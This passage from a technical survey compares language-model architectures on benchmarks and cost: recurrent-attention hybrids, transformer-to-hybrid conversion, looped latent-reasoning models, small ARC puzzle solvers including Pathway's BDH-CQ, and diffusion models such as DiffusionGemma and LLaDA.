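MiniMax's other reasons were practical. Recurrent layers were more sensitive to rounding, and the software for them was less mature. Chat services save a lot of computation by reusing stored results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. A server can cut a KV cache at any token and reuse the part before the cut. A recurrent memory contains everything read so far, so the server has to save a separate copy at each point where it might resume. MiniMax considered these problems solvable.

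MiniMax published no figures for the reasoning deficits, so their size is hard to judge. They also may not apply to newer recurrent layers. Wang and colleagues group Lightning Attention with RetNet because both let the memory fade at a fixed rate. In their tests, RetNet hybrids had almost no recall. Kimi Delta Attention instead forgets selectively and corrects what it has stored. MiniMax's experience is good evidence that standard benchmarks can miss a serious loss, but weaker evidence that every hybrid has one.

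*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does give figures for a second experiment, in which MiniMax replaced some of M2's full attention with sliding windows. The last three rows of the table are for models that had also been fine-tuned.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
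| RULER, several retrievals, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation from Kalamang, learned from a book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The knowledge test would not have revealed the losses on long inputs. But MiniMax had added the windows to a model that already used full attention, then trained it further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. MiniMax found that the attention heads that retrieve distant text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards, so a model trained with windows from the start might have developed these heads in the layers that kept full attention.

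MiniMax hasn't given up on cheaper attention. According to VentureBeat, its next model, M3, uses a form of sparse attention.

### Sliding windows instead of recurrent layers

If a few full-attention layers do most of the retrieval, the other layers might not need a long memory. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, a model that combined sliding-window attention with some full attention scored 53.8% on short texts, almost the same as the hybrid that mixes Mamba-2 and attention by layer (54.0%). The sliding-window model did slightly worse at summarising, and its cache was about 50% larger.

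Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that whether full attention works better with windows or with recurrent layers depends on training. They tested both combinations in models of up to about a billion parameters, using windows of 128 tokens. After training on texts of 4,000 tokens, the models with windows did better on longer texts. Training all the models on another 5 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000, helped the recurrent hybrids more, and they overtook the models with windows. The change was largest in models that mix by layer. Models with windows seem to pick up patterns from short texts that are hard to change later, and widening the windows during the long-text training reduced this problem.

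Some designs combine windowed attention with recurrent layers, but a long window can keep the recurrent layers from learning. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found that models trained with long windows relied on them even for recall, made little use of their recurrent memory, and did badly on texts longer than those in training. Randomly shortening the window during training forced the models to use that memory.

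### Are the comparisons fair?

A transformer can lose a comparison because it was tuned less carefully than the new design. For Kimi Linear, the training settings favoured the transformer. To measure how performance grows with size, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best settings for the attention-only models and reused them for the hybrids. But the recurrent layers were carefully tuned in other ways. In the small model, replacing one function in their output gate raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81, which is worse than attention alone, so a detail like this can matter more than the choice between a hybrid and a transformer.

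Position signals are a bigger concern. Like Olmo Hybrid, Kimi Linear has no rotation in its attention layers. When Zhang and colleagues added rotation, the model's average score on long inputs fell from 54.5 to 51.8, just below the attention-only model's 52.2. Liu and colleagues found that a full-attention model also improves when some of its layers have no rotation. So part of hybrids' advantage probably comes from a better way of handling position, which transformers could adopt too. The fairest comparison would be between a hybrid and a transformer that mixes attention layers with and without rotation, but neither the Kimi Linear nor the Olmo comparison at full size includes such a transformer.

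The benchmarks can also understate the advantages of full attention. Suppose 2% of tokens depend on exact recall. A hybrid that gave those tokens 60% less probability than a transformer does, and all other tokens 3% more, would still have lower perplexity. Small losses in recall add up when a task has many steps.

The direct evidence on multi-step reasoning is mixed. MiniMax saw performance drop, and Olmo Hybrid fell behind in mathematics after further training. Kimi Linear did slightly better than attention alone on AIME 2025 (21.3 against 20.6) and learned faster in reinforcement learning. Both AIME scores are far below those of current reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how a hybrid would do on the hardest problems. A more convincing test would train a large transformer and a large hybrid in the same way, including reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and compare them on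 long problems where each step depends on earlier ones.

### Converting a trained transformer

Pretraining is expensive, so many researchers convert an existing transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage procedure for doing this.

1. Every attention layer gets a recurrent counterpart, which starts from the same query, key and value matrices. Training adjusts it until its output is close to that of the attention layer for the same input.
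2. An algorithm chooses which layers keep full attention. The others switch to their recurrent counterparts.
3. The whole hybrid learns to reproduce the probabilities that the original transformer gives to each next token.
4. The hybrid trains on longer texts to recover its ability to use them.

In the second stage, choosing which layers keep attention is difficult because a 28-layer model that keeps it in 7 has nearly 1.2 million possible combinations. The simplest solution is to keep attention at regular intervals, but some layers of a trained transformer matter far more than others. HALO replaces attention in one layer at a time and measures how much performance drops. KL-LS instead restores attention to one layer at a time and measures how much closer the model gets to the original. Both methods test layers separately, so they can miss cases where two layers do the same job and the model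 needs only one of them.

Lan and colleagues instead test whole combinations of layers. Their method, FlashMorph2, gives every layer a score, samples combinations in which high-scoring layers are more likely to keep attention, and trains the weights and scores together. A layer's score rises if the hybrid reproduces the original model better when that layer keeps attention. On two small Qwen3 models, the average RULER score was 2.4 points higher than with their earlier method. Choosing the layers took less than four GPU-hours even for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the other stages.

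Lan and colleagues report that conversion does little harm to general language ability, so the main risk is to long-range retrieval. When MiniMax tried sliding windows, the retrieval loss was large even after a great deal of further training. The company notes that a model could keep full attention in the heads that retrieve distant text, but that finding all of them by hand is nearly impossible. Automatic selection helps, but methods that choose whole layers can still remove full attention from an important head in a layer that otherwise deals with nearby words. *HydraHead* (2026) addresses this by choosing between the two kinds of attention separately for each head.

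## Reasoning by repeating layers instead of writing words

The transformers and hybrids described so far send each token through every layer once, so a model that needs more steps has to write them out. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds computation without adding weights or text. Looping is a form of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate results stay in the model's internal vectors. Looped models do well for their number of weights, but much of that advantage disappears when ordinary models get the same amount of computation.

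### One block, many passes

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer into three parts. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors, e. A block of four layers then takes e and a working state s and returns a new state:

s ← R(e, s)

The model repeats this step r times, and then its last two layers turn the final s into probabilities for the next token. With r = 32, the model's eight layers perform as much computation as 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers used once each.

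The state starts as random numbers, and the model uses e again on every loop. A well-known method for finding √10 works similarly. It starts with a guess x, such as 3, and repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and 10/x. The first step gives 3.167 and the second gives 3.16228, which is correct to five decimal places. Every step uses the number 10 as well as the latest guess. In the same way, the looped model needs the input on every loop if the state is to settle on an answer that doesn't depend on its starting values.

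Looping relaxes the depth limit described earlier. If one loop can do one round of merging in the shuffled-cup task, a looped model can go from 1,000 swaps to a million by running 20 loops instead of 10. But the number of loops has to grow with the input's length. A model that always runs four loops still has a fixed depth, so the same theorem applies.

A loop can also pass on more information than a written token. Each token in Geiping and colleagues' model is one of 65,536 possibilities, or 16 bits, while the model's state has 5,280 numbers per token. But each loop overwrites the state, whereas written tokens remain available for later steps.

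### When to stop

Easy tokens need fewer loops than hard ones. Geiping and colleagues compare the model's predictions after successive loops and stop looping when they barely differ. Stopping early lowered the score on a conversation benchmark slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. It works because training used a random number of loops, 32 on average, so the model had to make usable predictions after few loops or many. The number of loops doesn't always match what people find hard. For example, the model took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics.

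*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance and several universities. After each loop, a small extra layer called an exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the chance of having stopped is 10% after the first loop, 37% after the second and 75% after the third. The software stops once this chance reaches a set threshold, so with a threshold of 50% it stops after the third loop. A lower threshold uses less computation but loses some accuracy.

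Training would normally push the gate towards always using the last loop, because later loops predict slightly better and so get more weight in training, which improves them further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the gate for spreading its probability across the loops. They then trained the gate separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error. The smaller Ouro model scored about 66% on the MMLU knowledge test with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always ran four.

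### Results from the first large looped models

Geiping and colleagues' main model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights, 1.5 billion of them in the loop, and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two earlier attempts at this size failed. In the first, the vectors for all tokens became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state, so 32 loops were no better than one.

Huginn solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 42% with 32 loops, writing out its working in both cases. The July 2024 version of Ai2's OLMo, which has twice as many weights, solved 29%. But Huginn scored 31% on MMLU, while OLMo scored 50%. Huginn's training data contained an unusually large share of mathematics and code.

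Geiping and colleagues also trained the same design with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion training tokens, this version solved 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped version solved 10%. The looped model ran 132 layers per token in this test and the single-pass model ran 8, so the extra computation alone might explain the gap.

Ouro comes in two sizes, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It loops its entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. Zhu and colleagues cut the number of loops from eight to four after training became unstable. The table compares both models with larger ones from Alibaba's Qwen3 family before any fine-tuning.

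| Test | Ouro 1.4B, four loops | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

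Ouro roughly matches models with about three times as many weights, but it doesn't use less computation. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters, and the larger Ouro model does about as much as an ordinary model with 10 billion. The training data also differ. The last stage of Ouro's pretraining included many questions with worked solutions, which may account for some of its lead on MATH500.

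Looping didn't make written reasoning unnecessary either. After fine-tuning on long written solutions, the larger Ouro scored 50.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, about the same as Qwen3-4B (51.3%) and well below Qwen3-8B (66.7%). Running more loops than in training made it worse:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

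*Parcae* (2026) reports that the performance of models trained with a random number of loops levels off instead. In both cases, users can't make the model solve ever harder problems just by letting it loop for longer.

### Does the gain survive at equal computation?

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) tested whether running one block of layers r times can replace r different blocks in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* All their models ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. The looped models had two unshared layers at each end and, between them, a shared block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that ran 2, 4 or 8 times. From 116 training runs, they estimated that r passes through a block are worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes are therefore worth about 1.9 blocks but take as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million weights and four passes predicts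 text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary model with a billion.

The gap persisted in a run that used about 20 times as much computation as the largest of these. The looped model gave each correct token about 6% less probability than the ordinary one did. But the exponent depends on the design. Widening the connection between loops raised it to 0.65. Computing gradients only for the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did to save memory, lowered it to 0.38.

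The looped model in this experiment has fewer weights than the ordinary model it is compared with, so it can store fewer facts. Zhu and colleagues tested storage with invented biographies and found that their models stored about 2 bits per weight, with or without loops. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this disadvantage by using mixture-of-experts models, where designers can add weights without adding much computation. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, and the looped model runs the middle six twice, which makes 18 layer passes. The looped model uses vectors of 1,056 entries instead of 1,280 to offset the extra computation, and 288 experts per layer instead of 192 to recover the lost weights. The design also keeps the KV cache about the same size.

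Under these conditions, looped models did better than ordinary ones at every size, up to 54 billion weights. They reached the same prediction error with 7–18% less training computation, and they gained most on code. Two passes worked better than three or four. The looped models were also deeper and narrower, so part of the gain may come from their shape.

The two results are compatible if looping hurts mainly because the model loses weights. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. Its looped models did worse than unlooped ones at equal computation when the lost weights were not restored, both with and without experts. A developer who is short of memory for weights faces a different choice, which is how many times to loop a fixed number of weights. *Parcae* finds that the best number of loops grows by a factor of about 2.5 for every tenfold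 increase in the training budget.

It is less clear whether loops help specifically with reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic in one go, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, 5 × 7 + 9 gives 44, so the answer is 21. On the longest expressions, a model that ran three layers four times got 92% right, while a model with 12 different layers got 35% using the same amount of computation. This suggests that repeating layers makes it easier to learn a procedure that repeats.

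The evidence from language models is mixed. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, though their models were small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with two ordinary ones of 24 and 72 layers. The looped model scored between them on all 11 benchmarks, and it was furthest behind the 72-layer model in mathematics, where one would expect loops to help most. Looping can also make a model worse. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a small model that ran its layers three times without special measures to stabilise training had a perplexity of 27.6, compared with 26.3 for a single pass.

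### A separate cache for every loop

Each loop changes the vectors, so it also produces new keys and values. The smaller Ouro has 24 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers for a token's keys and 2,048 for its values. At 2 bytes per number, one pass adds about 197 kB per token to the cache, and four passes add 786 kB. For 100,000 tokens, that comes to 79 GB, while the weights take up less than 3 GB. Having fewer weights therefore does little to reduce memory on long inputs. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that loops also delay every token, because each loop has to wait for the previous one to finish.

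The obvious remedy is to keep only the final loop's keys and values and let all loops use them. Zhu and colleagues found that this works while Ouro generates text. Its GSM8K score stayed at 78.9, but fell to 18.7 when they kept the first loop's cache instead. Sharing the cache while the model processed the prompt lowered the score by more than 10 points.

*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why sharing works in some models and not in others. With sharing, Huginn lost less than half a point on a set of benchmarks, while both Ouro models lost around 30 points. Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, which encourages the state to settle. Once it has settled, the keys from different loops are nearly the same, so the final ones can replace the rest. Ouro was trained with a fixed number of loops, which doesn't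 encourage the state to settle in this way.

A 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae model trained with random loops still lost 7 points with sharing. Prairie and colleagues traced the error to the first layer of the first loop, where sharing shifted every token's vector in almost the same direction. They corrected it with some further training in which the first loop uses the final loop's keys and values. A newly trained model of the same size then scored 37.4 with or without sharing. In one test, sharing cut total memory use from 64 GB to 22 GB.

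In simulations, sharing let a busy server process up to 24% more tokens per second but made no difference under light load. Sharing removes most of the extra memory that loops need, but not the extra computation or delay.

### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

Coconut, a method from 2024, replaces the written chain of thought with latent reasoning. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, in place of the embedding of a written token. After several of these "continuous thoughts", it writes the answer in ordinary text. Each thought takes up a position in the sequence, as a token would, whereas a looped model does its extra work within a single position.

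*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what such a vector can hold. To find a route through a network, a written chain of thought has to follow one branch at a time and go back if that branch fails. In theory, a single vector can represent all the points reached so far, and the next step can extend every route at once. However, a model can pick written tokens at random, which helps with tasks such as approximate counting.

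Training on written reasoning is easy to run in parallel because the whole solution already exists. Continuous thoughts have to be computed one at a time, because each takes the previous one as input. With six thoughts, the model has to finish six passes in order before starting on the answer, and the gradients have to travel back through all of them. The same obstacle slowed recurrent networks before 2017. Looped models mostly avoid it because all the tokens in a text can go through the first loop together, then the second, so the number of consecutive passes doesn't grow with the length of the text.

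There are also no examples of good continuous thoughts to train on, so Coconut starts by training on written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. Engdahl and colleagues note that this schedule is essential to its performance. In the original study's logic tasks, control models trained on a similar schedule achieved much of the same result, so the vectors themselves may explain only part of Coconut's performance.

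### Small networks that solve puzzles

The most striking results for latent reasoning come from tiny networks trained on puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two recurrent modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other. It revises its answer over several rounds, and training scores the answer after each round. HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high (34.5%) and Claude 3.7 (21.2%). It also solved hard Sudokus and found shortest paths through mazes.

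ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, found that the score came mostly from repeated revision and the way HRM trained on the puzzles, and that the two-speed hierarchy contributed little. Drawing on this analysis, Engdahl and colleagues explain that HRM trains on the example grids of the test puzzles, but not on their hidden answers. The software makes many altered copies of each puzzle, gives each copy its own learned label, and combines the predictions for the copies by voting. HRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

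Later results support the view that the hierarchy matters little. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, uses a single network of about 7 million parameters to repeatedly update a latent state and a draft answer. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Loops may not be necessary either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer on the test puzzles' examples in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

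These results don't show that the networks can reason in general. The puzzles require no language and almost no knowledge of the world, and their rules combine a limited set of ideas such as symmetry, counting and containment. A network trained only on them can be very good at searching that small space and useless for anything else. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* illustrates this with a program that has no neural network but solves 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. HRM-Text, a later language model with a billion parameters, is a better test of the approach, and Engdahl and colleagues describe its results in knowledge, reading and mathematics as strong.

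The small solvers' scores are also no longer near the top. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's competition.

### Pathway's "post-transformer" model

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that BDH-CQ, a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters from the company Pathway, costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. BDH-CQ builds on *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which presents a brain-inspired language model and reports that the model performs as well as a transformer. That model uses a form of linear attention, so it belongs with the models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

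BDH-CQ combines such a memory with looping. As it reads each example D, it updates the memory S. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly updating a workspace H, and decodes only the final result:

S ← U(S, D)

H ← F(H, S)

Unlike HRM, Pathway's model doesn't train on the test puzzles' examples, and its weights stay fixed while it solves a puzzle. It can therefore attempt a new puzzle immediately, which is an advance over the earlier puzzle solvers. More latent computation also raises the share of puzzles it solves, from 21% at low effort to 29.5% at high effort. Pathway keeps the exact update rules and the full training method secret, so outsiders can't test which part of the design is responsible for these results.

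The figure of 11 times compares the cost of BDH-CQ with that of GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting, which scored 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1. Engdahl and colleagues measured 0.85 seconds of computation per puzzle on an Nvidia H200 chip, or $0.0007 per puzzle at $3 an hour. But they also give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the same score, measured at the system's standard setting, so the ratio depends heavily on which figures are used.

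| Luna price | BDH-CQ cost per puzzle | Luna cost per puzzle | Luna cost ÷ BDH-CQ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's July price cut | $0.0007 | $0.040 | 57 |
| After the 80% cut | $0.0007 | $0.008 | 11 |
| After the 80% cut | $0.00265 | $0.008 | 3 |

All three comparisons set Pathway's hardware cost against the price OpenAI charges its customers. They also compare a specialist with a general-purpose model, as Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* acknowledges. Luna can write a letter or correct a program, while BDH-CQ handles only coloured grids. Vakde's transformer is closer to BDH-CQ. Training it and running it on all 400 public test puzzles cost 67 cents, or about $0.0017 per puzzle, and it solved 44% of them. It trained on the puzzles' examples, which BDH-CQ doesn't need to do, but its result makes it hard to attribute BDH-CQ's low cost to abandoning the transformer.

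The score is probably right, since several people have reproduced it, though none is fully independent of Pathway. Two of the testers, from Bielik AI and New York University, co-wrote the paper. A third, Łukasz Kaiser, helped invent the transformer, and Pathway (2026) lists him among its investors and advisers. BDH-CQ also solved 59% of ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, but Engdahl and colleagues list ConceptARC among their training data sources, so that result is weak evidence of how well the model handles new problems.

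Experiments by BDH-CQ's developers show where the model's rules stop working. When the examples showed how to sort two to four bars by height, it sorted five almost perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 cases right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Including an example with eight bars raised its score on eight bars to about half. It could both rotate and move a pattern in every case, but it never managed to both swap two colours and move the pattern. A system that had learned sorting as a general procedure should not depend so much on the number of bars.

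Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in an interview (Lorica, 2026, *What Comes After Transformers?*) that words are not the best medium for reasoning. The company now plans to build a language model that reasons in latent space. Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow the same scaling laws as transformers, but they give no measurements. Their published evidence for latent reasoning in BDH-CQ comes from puzzles, so it is weak evidence on whether latent reasoning could replace written reasoning in a language model.

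## Generating text out of order, and predicting without text

Looped models change how much computation goes into each token, while diffusion language models change the order in which tokens are generated. Most diffusion language models still use attention, so they replace left-to-right generation but keep the transformer. The fastest ones generate text several times as fast as similar left-to-right models when serving one user, but they are usually less accurate. Joint-embedding predictive architectures predict something other than text, and their best results are in video and robotics.

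### Masked diffusion on a short sentence

Take the sentence *She flew to New York*. In training, the software picks a random masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. With t = 0.6, the model might receive *She ___ to ___ ___*. It predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and training reduces the loss

−(1/t) × (log p(flew) + log p(New) + log p(York))

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from counting more just because they have more blanks. Since t varies, the same model learns both to fill a single gap and to write from nothing.

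To answer a question, the model starts with a row of blanks. Suppose its most probable guesses after the first pass are *She* and *to*. The software keeps those two and blanks out the others. The second pass might add *flew* and *New*, and the third *York*. The model would then have produced five tokens in three passes, while a left-to-right model would need five.

Fewer passes save time because generating one token at a time for one user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, and processing many positions in the same pass uses them.

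The drawback is that tokens chosen in the same pass can contradict each other. Suppose New York and Los Angeles are equally likely destinations. The model gives separate probabilities for each position, with 50% each for *New* and *Los* in the first and 50% each for *York* and *Angeles* in the second. If the software draws both words at once, half the results will be *New Angeles* or *Los York*. Filling one position first avoids this but takes another pass.

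An ordinary KV cache doesn't work here either, because it relies on stored keys and values staying the same. A masked diffusion model lets every token attend to later ones, so when *York* replaces a blank, the keys and values of *She* change too. With a 4,000-token prompt, a 1,000-token answer and 64 passes, the model processes 320,000 positions, compared with about 5,000 for a left-to-right model with a cache.

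Most developers now compromise by generating text in blocks, from left to right. The model fills in the tokens within a block in any order, caches the block and moves on to the next. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion language models do this, usually with blocks of 4 to 32 tokens.

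### The first large models

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method works with 8 billion parameters. Its model, LLaDA, scored 65.9 on the MMLU knowledge test, about the same as Meta's Llama 3 8B (65.4), after training on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion. LLaDA scored lower than Llama 3 on the BBH reasoning tasks (49.8 versus 57.6).

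Mercury, from the startup Inception Labs, was the first commercial diffusion language model, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). *Text Generation by Diffusion* reports that the smaller version of Mercury Coder generates 1,109 tokens per second on an H100, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. Both versions of Mercury Coder scored lower than DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, a left-to-right model, on all six coding benchmarks. Google DeepMind demonstrated another fast diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025 but did not release its weights.

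*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters by the end of 2025. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead kept LLaDA's size and trained a new version, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on a slightly different set, well behind Qwen2.5's 77.1. Qwen2.5 had also been through reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the gap.

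### DiffusionGemma and its left-to-right twin

The most informative comparison comes from Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The researchers took the already trained Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, and retrained it to generate text in blocks of 256 tokens. The retraining used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

DiffusionGemma starts each block with random words instead of blanks. After each pass, it accepts tokens, most certain first, until their combined uncertainty reaches a small limit, then replaces the rest with new random words. In the New York example, it would accept only one of the two uncertain words. It can also change accepted words until the block is finished. It stops when its uncertainty is low and two passes in a row give the same text, which takes about 12 passes on average.

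The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 and two other diffusion models, with written reasoning turned on for every model that supports it. The second column shows DiffusionGemma's results when the same weights generate one token at a time.

| Test | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100B) | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
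| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | – | – |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4, even though Gemma 4 used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. But DiffusionGemma scored lower on every test in the table. On AIME, switching the same weights back to left-to-right generation recovers 15 of the 19 lost points, so most of that loss comes from the way the model generates text. On LiveCodeBench, the switch recovers only 2 of the 8 lost points. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter reasoning, which the report gives as one reason for its lower scores.

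The speeds are for a single user. Each pass takes about 13.6 milliseconds and yields nearly 20 tokens. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users' requests together, and at around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total output. According to the report, the team had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large numbers of users.

Figures for the other models are harder to compare. The LLaDA test used eight newer chips. Inception gives Mercury 2's speed as 1,009 tokens per second, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, while Google measured 600 through the public service. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on two of the tests, so a diffusion model can be both fast and strong in mathematics and programming. But Mercury 2's size is secret, so we can't tell whether the two models are similar in size.

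Revising a draft can help when the start of an answer depends on the end. Google asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, without written reasoning, to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the explanation. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −25, the right answer, as it generated the steps in the same block. This is one example, and a left-to-right model can avoid the problem by reasoning first.

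Diffusion may be most useful as an addition to left-to-right models. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes Uno, which keeps an ordinary model's weights and adds a small set of diffusion weights that draw several tokens at once from the same probabilities as the original model. It runs up to three times as fast without losing quality. An 8-billion-parameter Uno beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and reasoning over long inputs.

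### The cost of training

One study found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as left-to-right models to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues later revisited this figure with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters.

Part of the gap came from the scoring. The usual method averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, but in use the model first fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence. Scoring the same models in that order reduced the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. Using blocks of 32 tokens and separate layers for finished and unfinished text reduced it further, to 7.8. With the same design, it fell to 4.6 with blocks of 8 and 3.0 with blocks of 4.

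The penalty therefore shrinks as the model gets closer to writing from left to right. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lists older results with the same pattern. On a standard set of news sentences, perplexity was 31.8 for masked diffusion over the whole text, 28.2 with four-token blocks and 22.8 for a left-to-right transformer. But a model with four-token blocks can produce at most four tokens per pass, so it loses much of the possible speed.

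### Learning from limited data

Extra computation might be worthwhile if high-quality text runs out and developers have to train on the same text many times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models on small datasets. With 100 million tokens of text, left-to-right models did best after 50 repetitions and then began to memorise. Diffusion models were still improving at 500 repetitions.

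*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million different tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. The paper also compared a diffusion model with a left-to-right model, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model scored higher on coding benchmarks. One likely reason is that a diffusion model rarely gets the same exercise twice, since a text of L tokens can be masked in 2ᴸ ways but has only L beginnings for a left-to-right model to continue from.

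Later work suggests that the left-to-right models in these comparisons were badly set up for repeated data. Both studies used a standard amount of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training and so discourages memorising. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay. The table shows the prediction error of 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million unique tokens.

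| Weight decay | Left to right | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true error, so the two models with strong weight decay are about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens and reports that left-to-right models can match it with similar measures.

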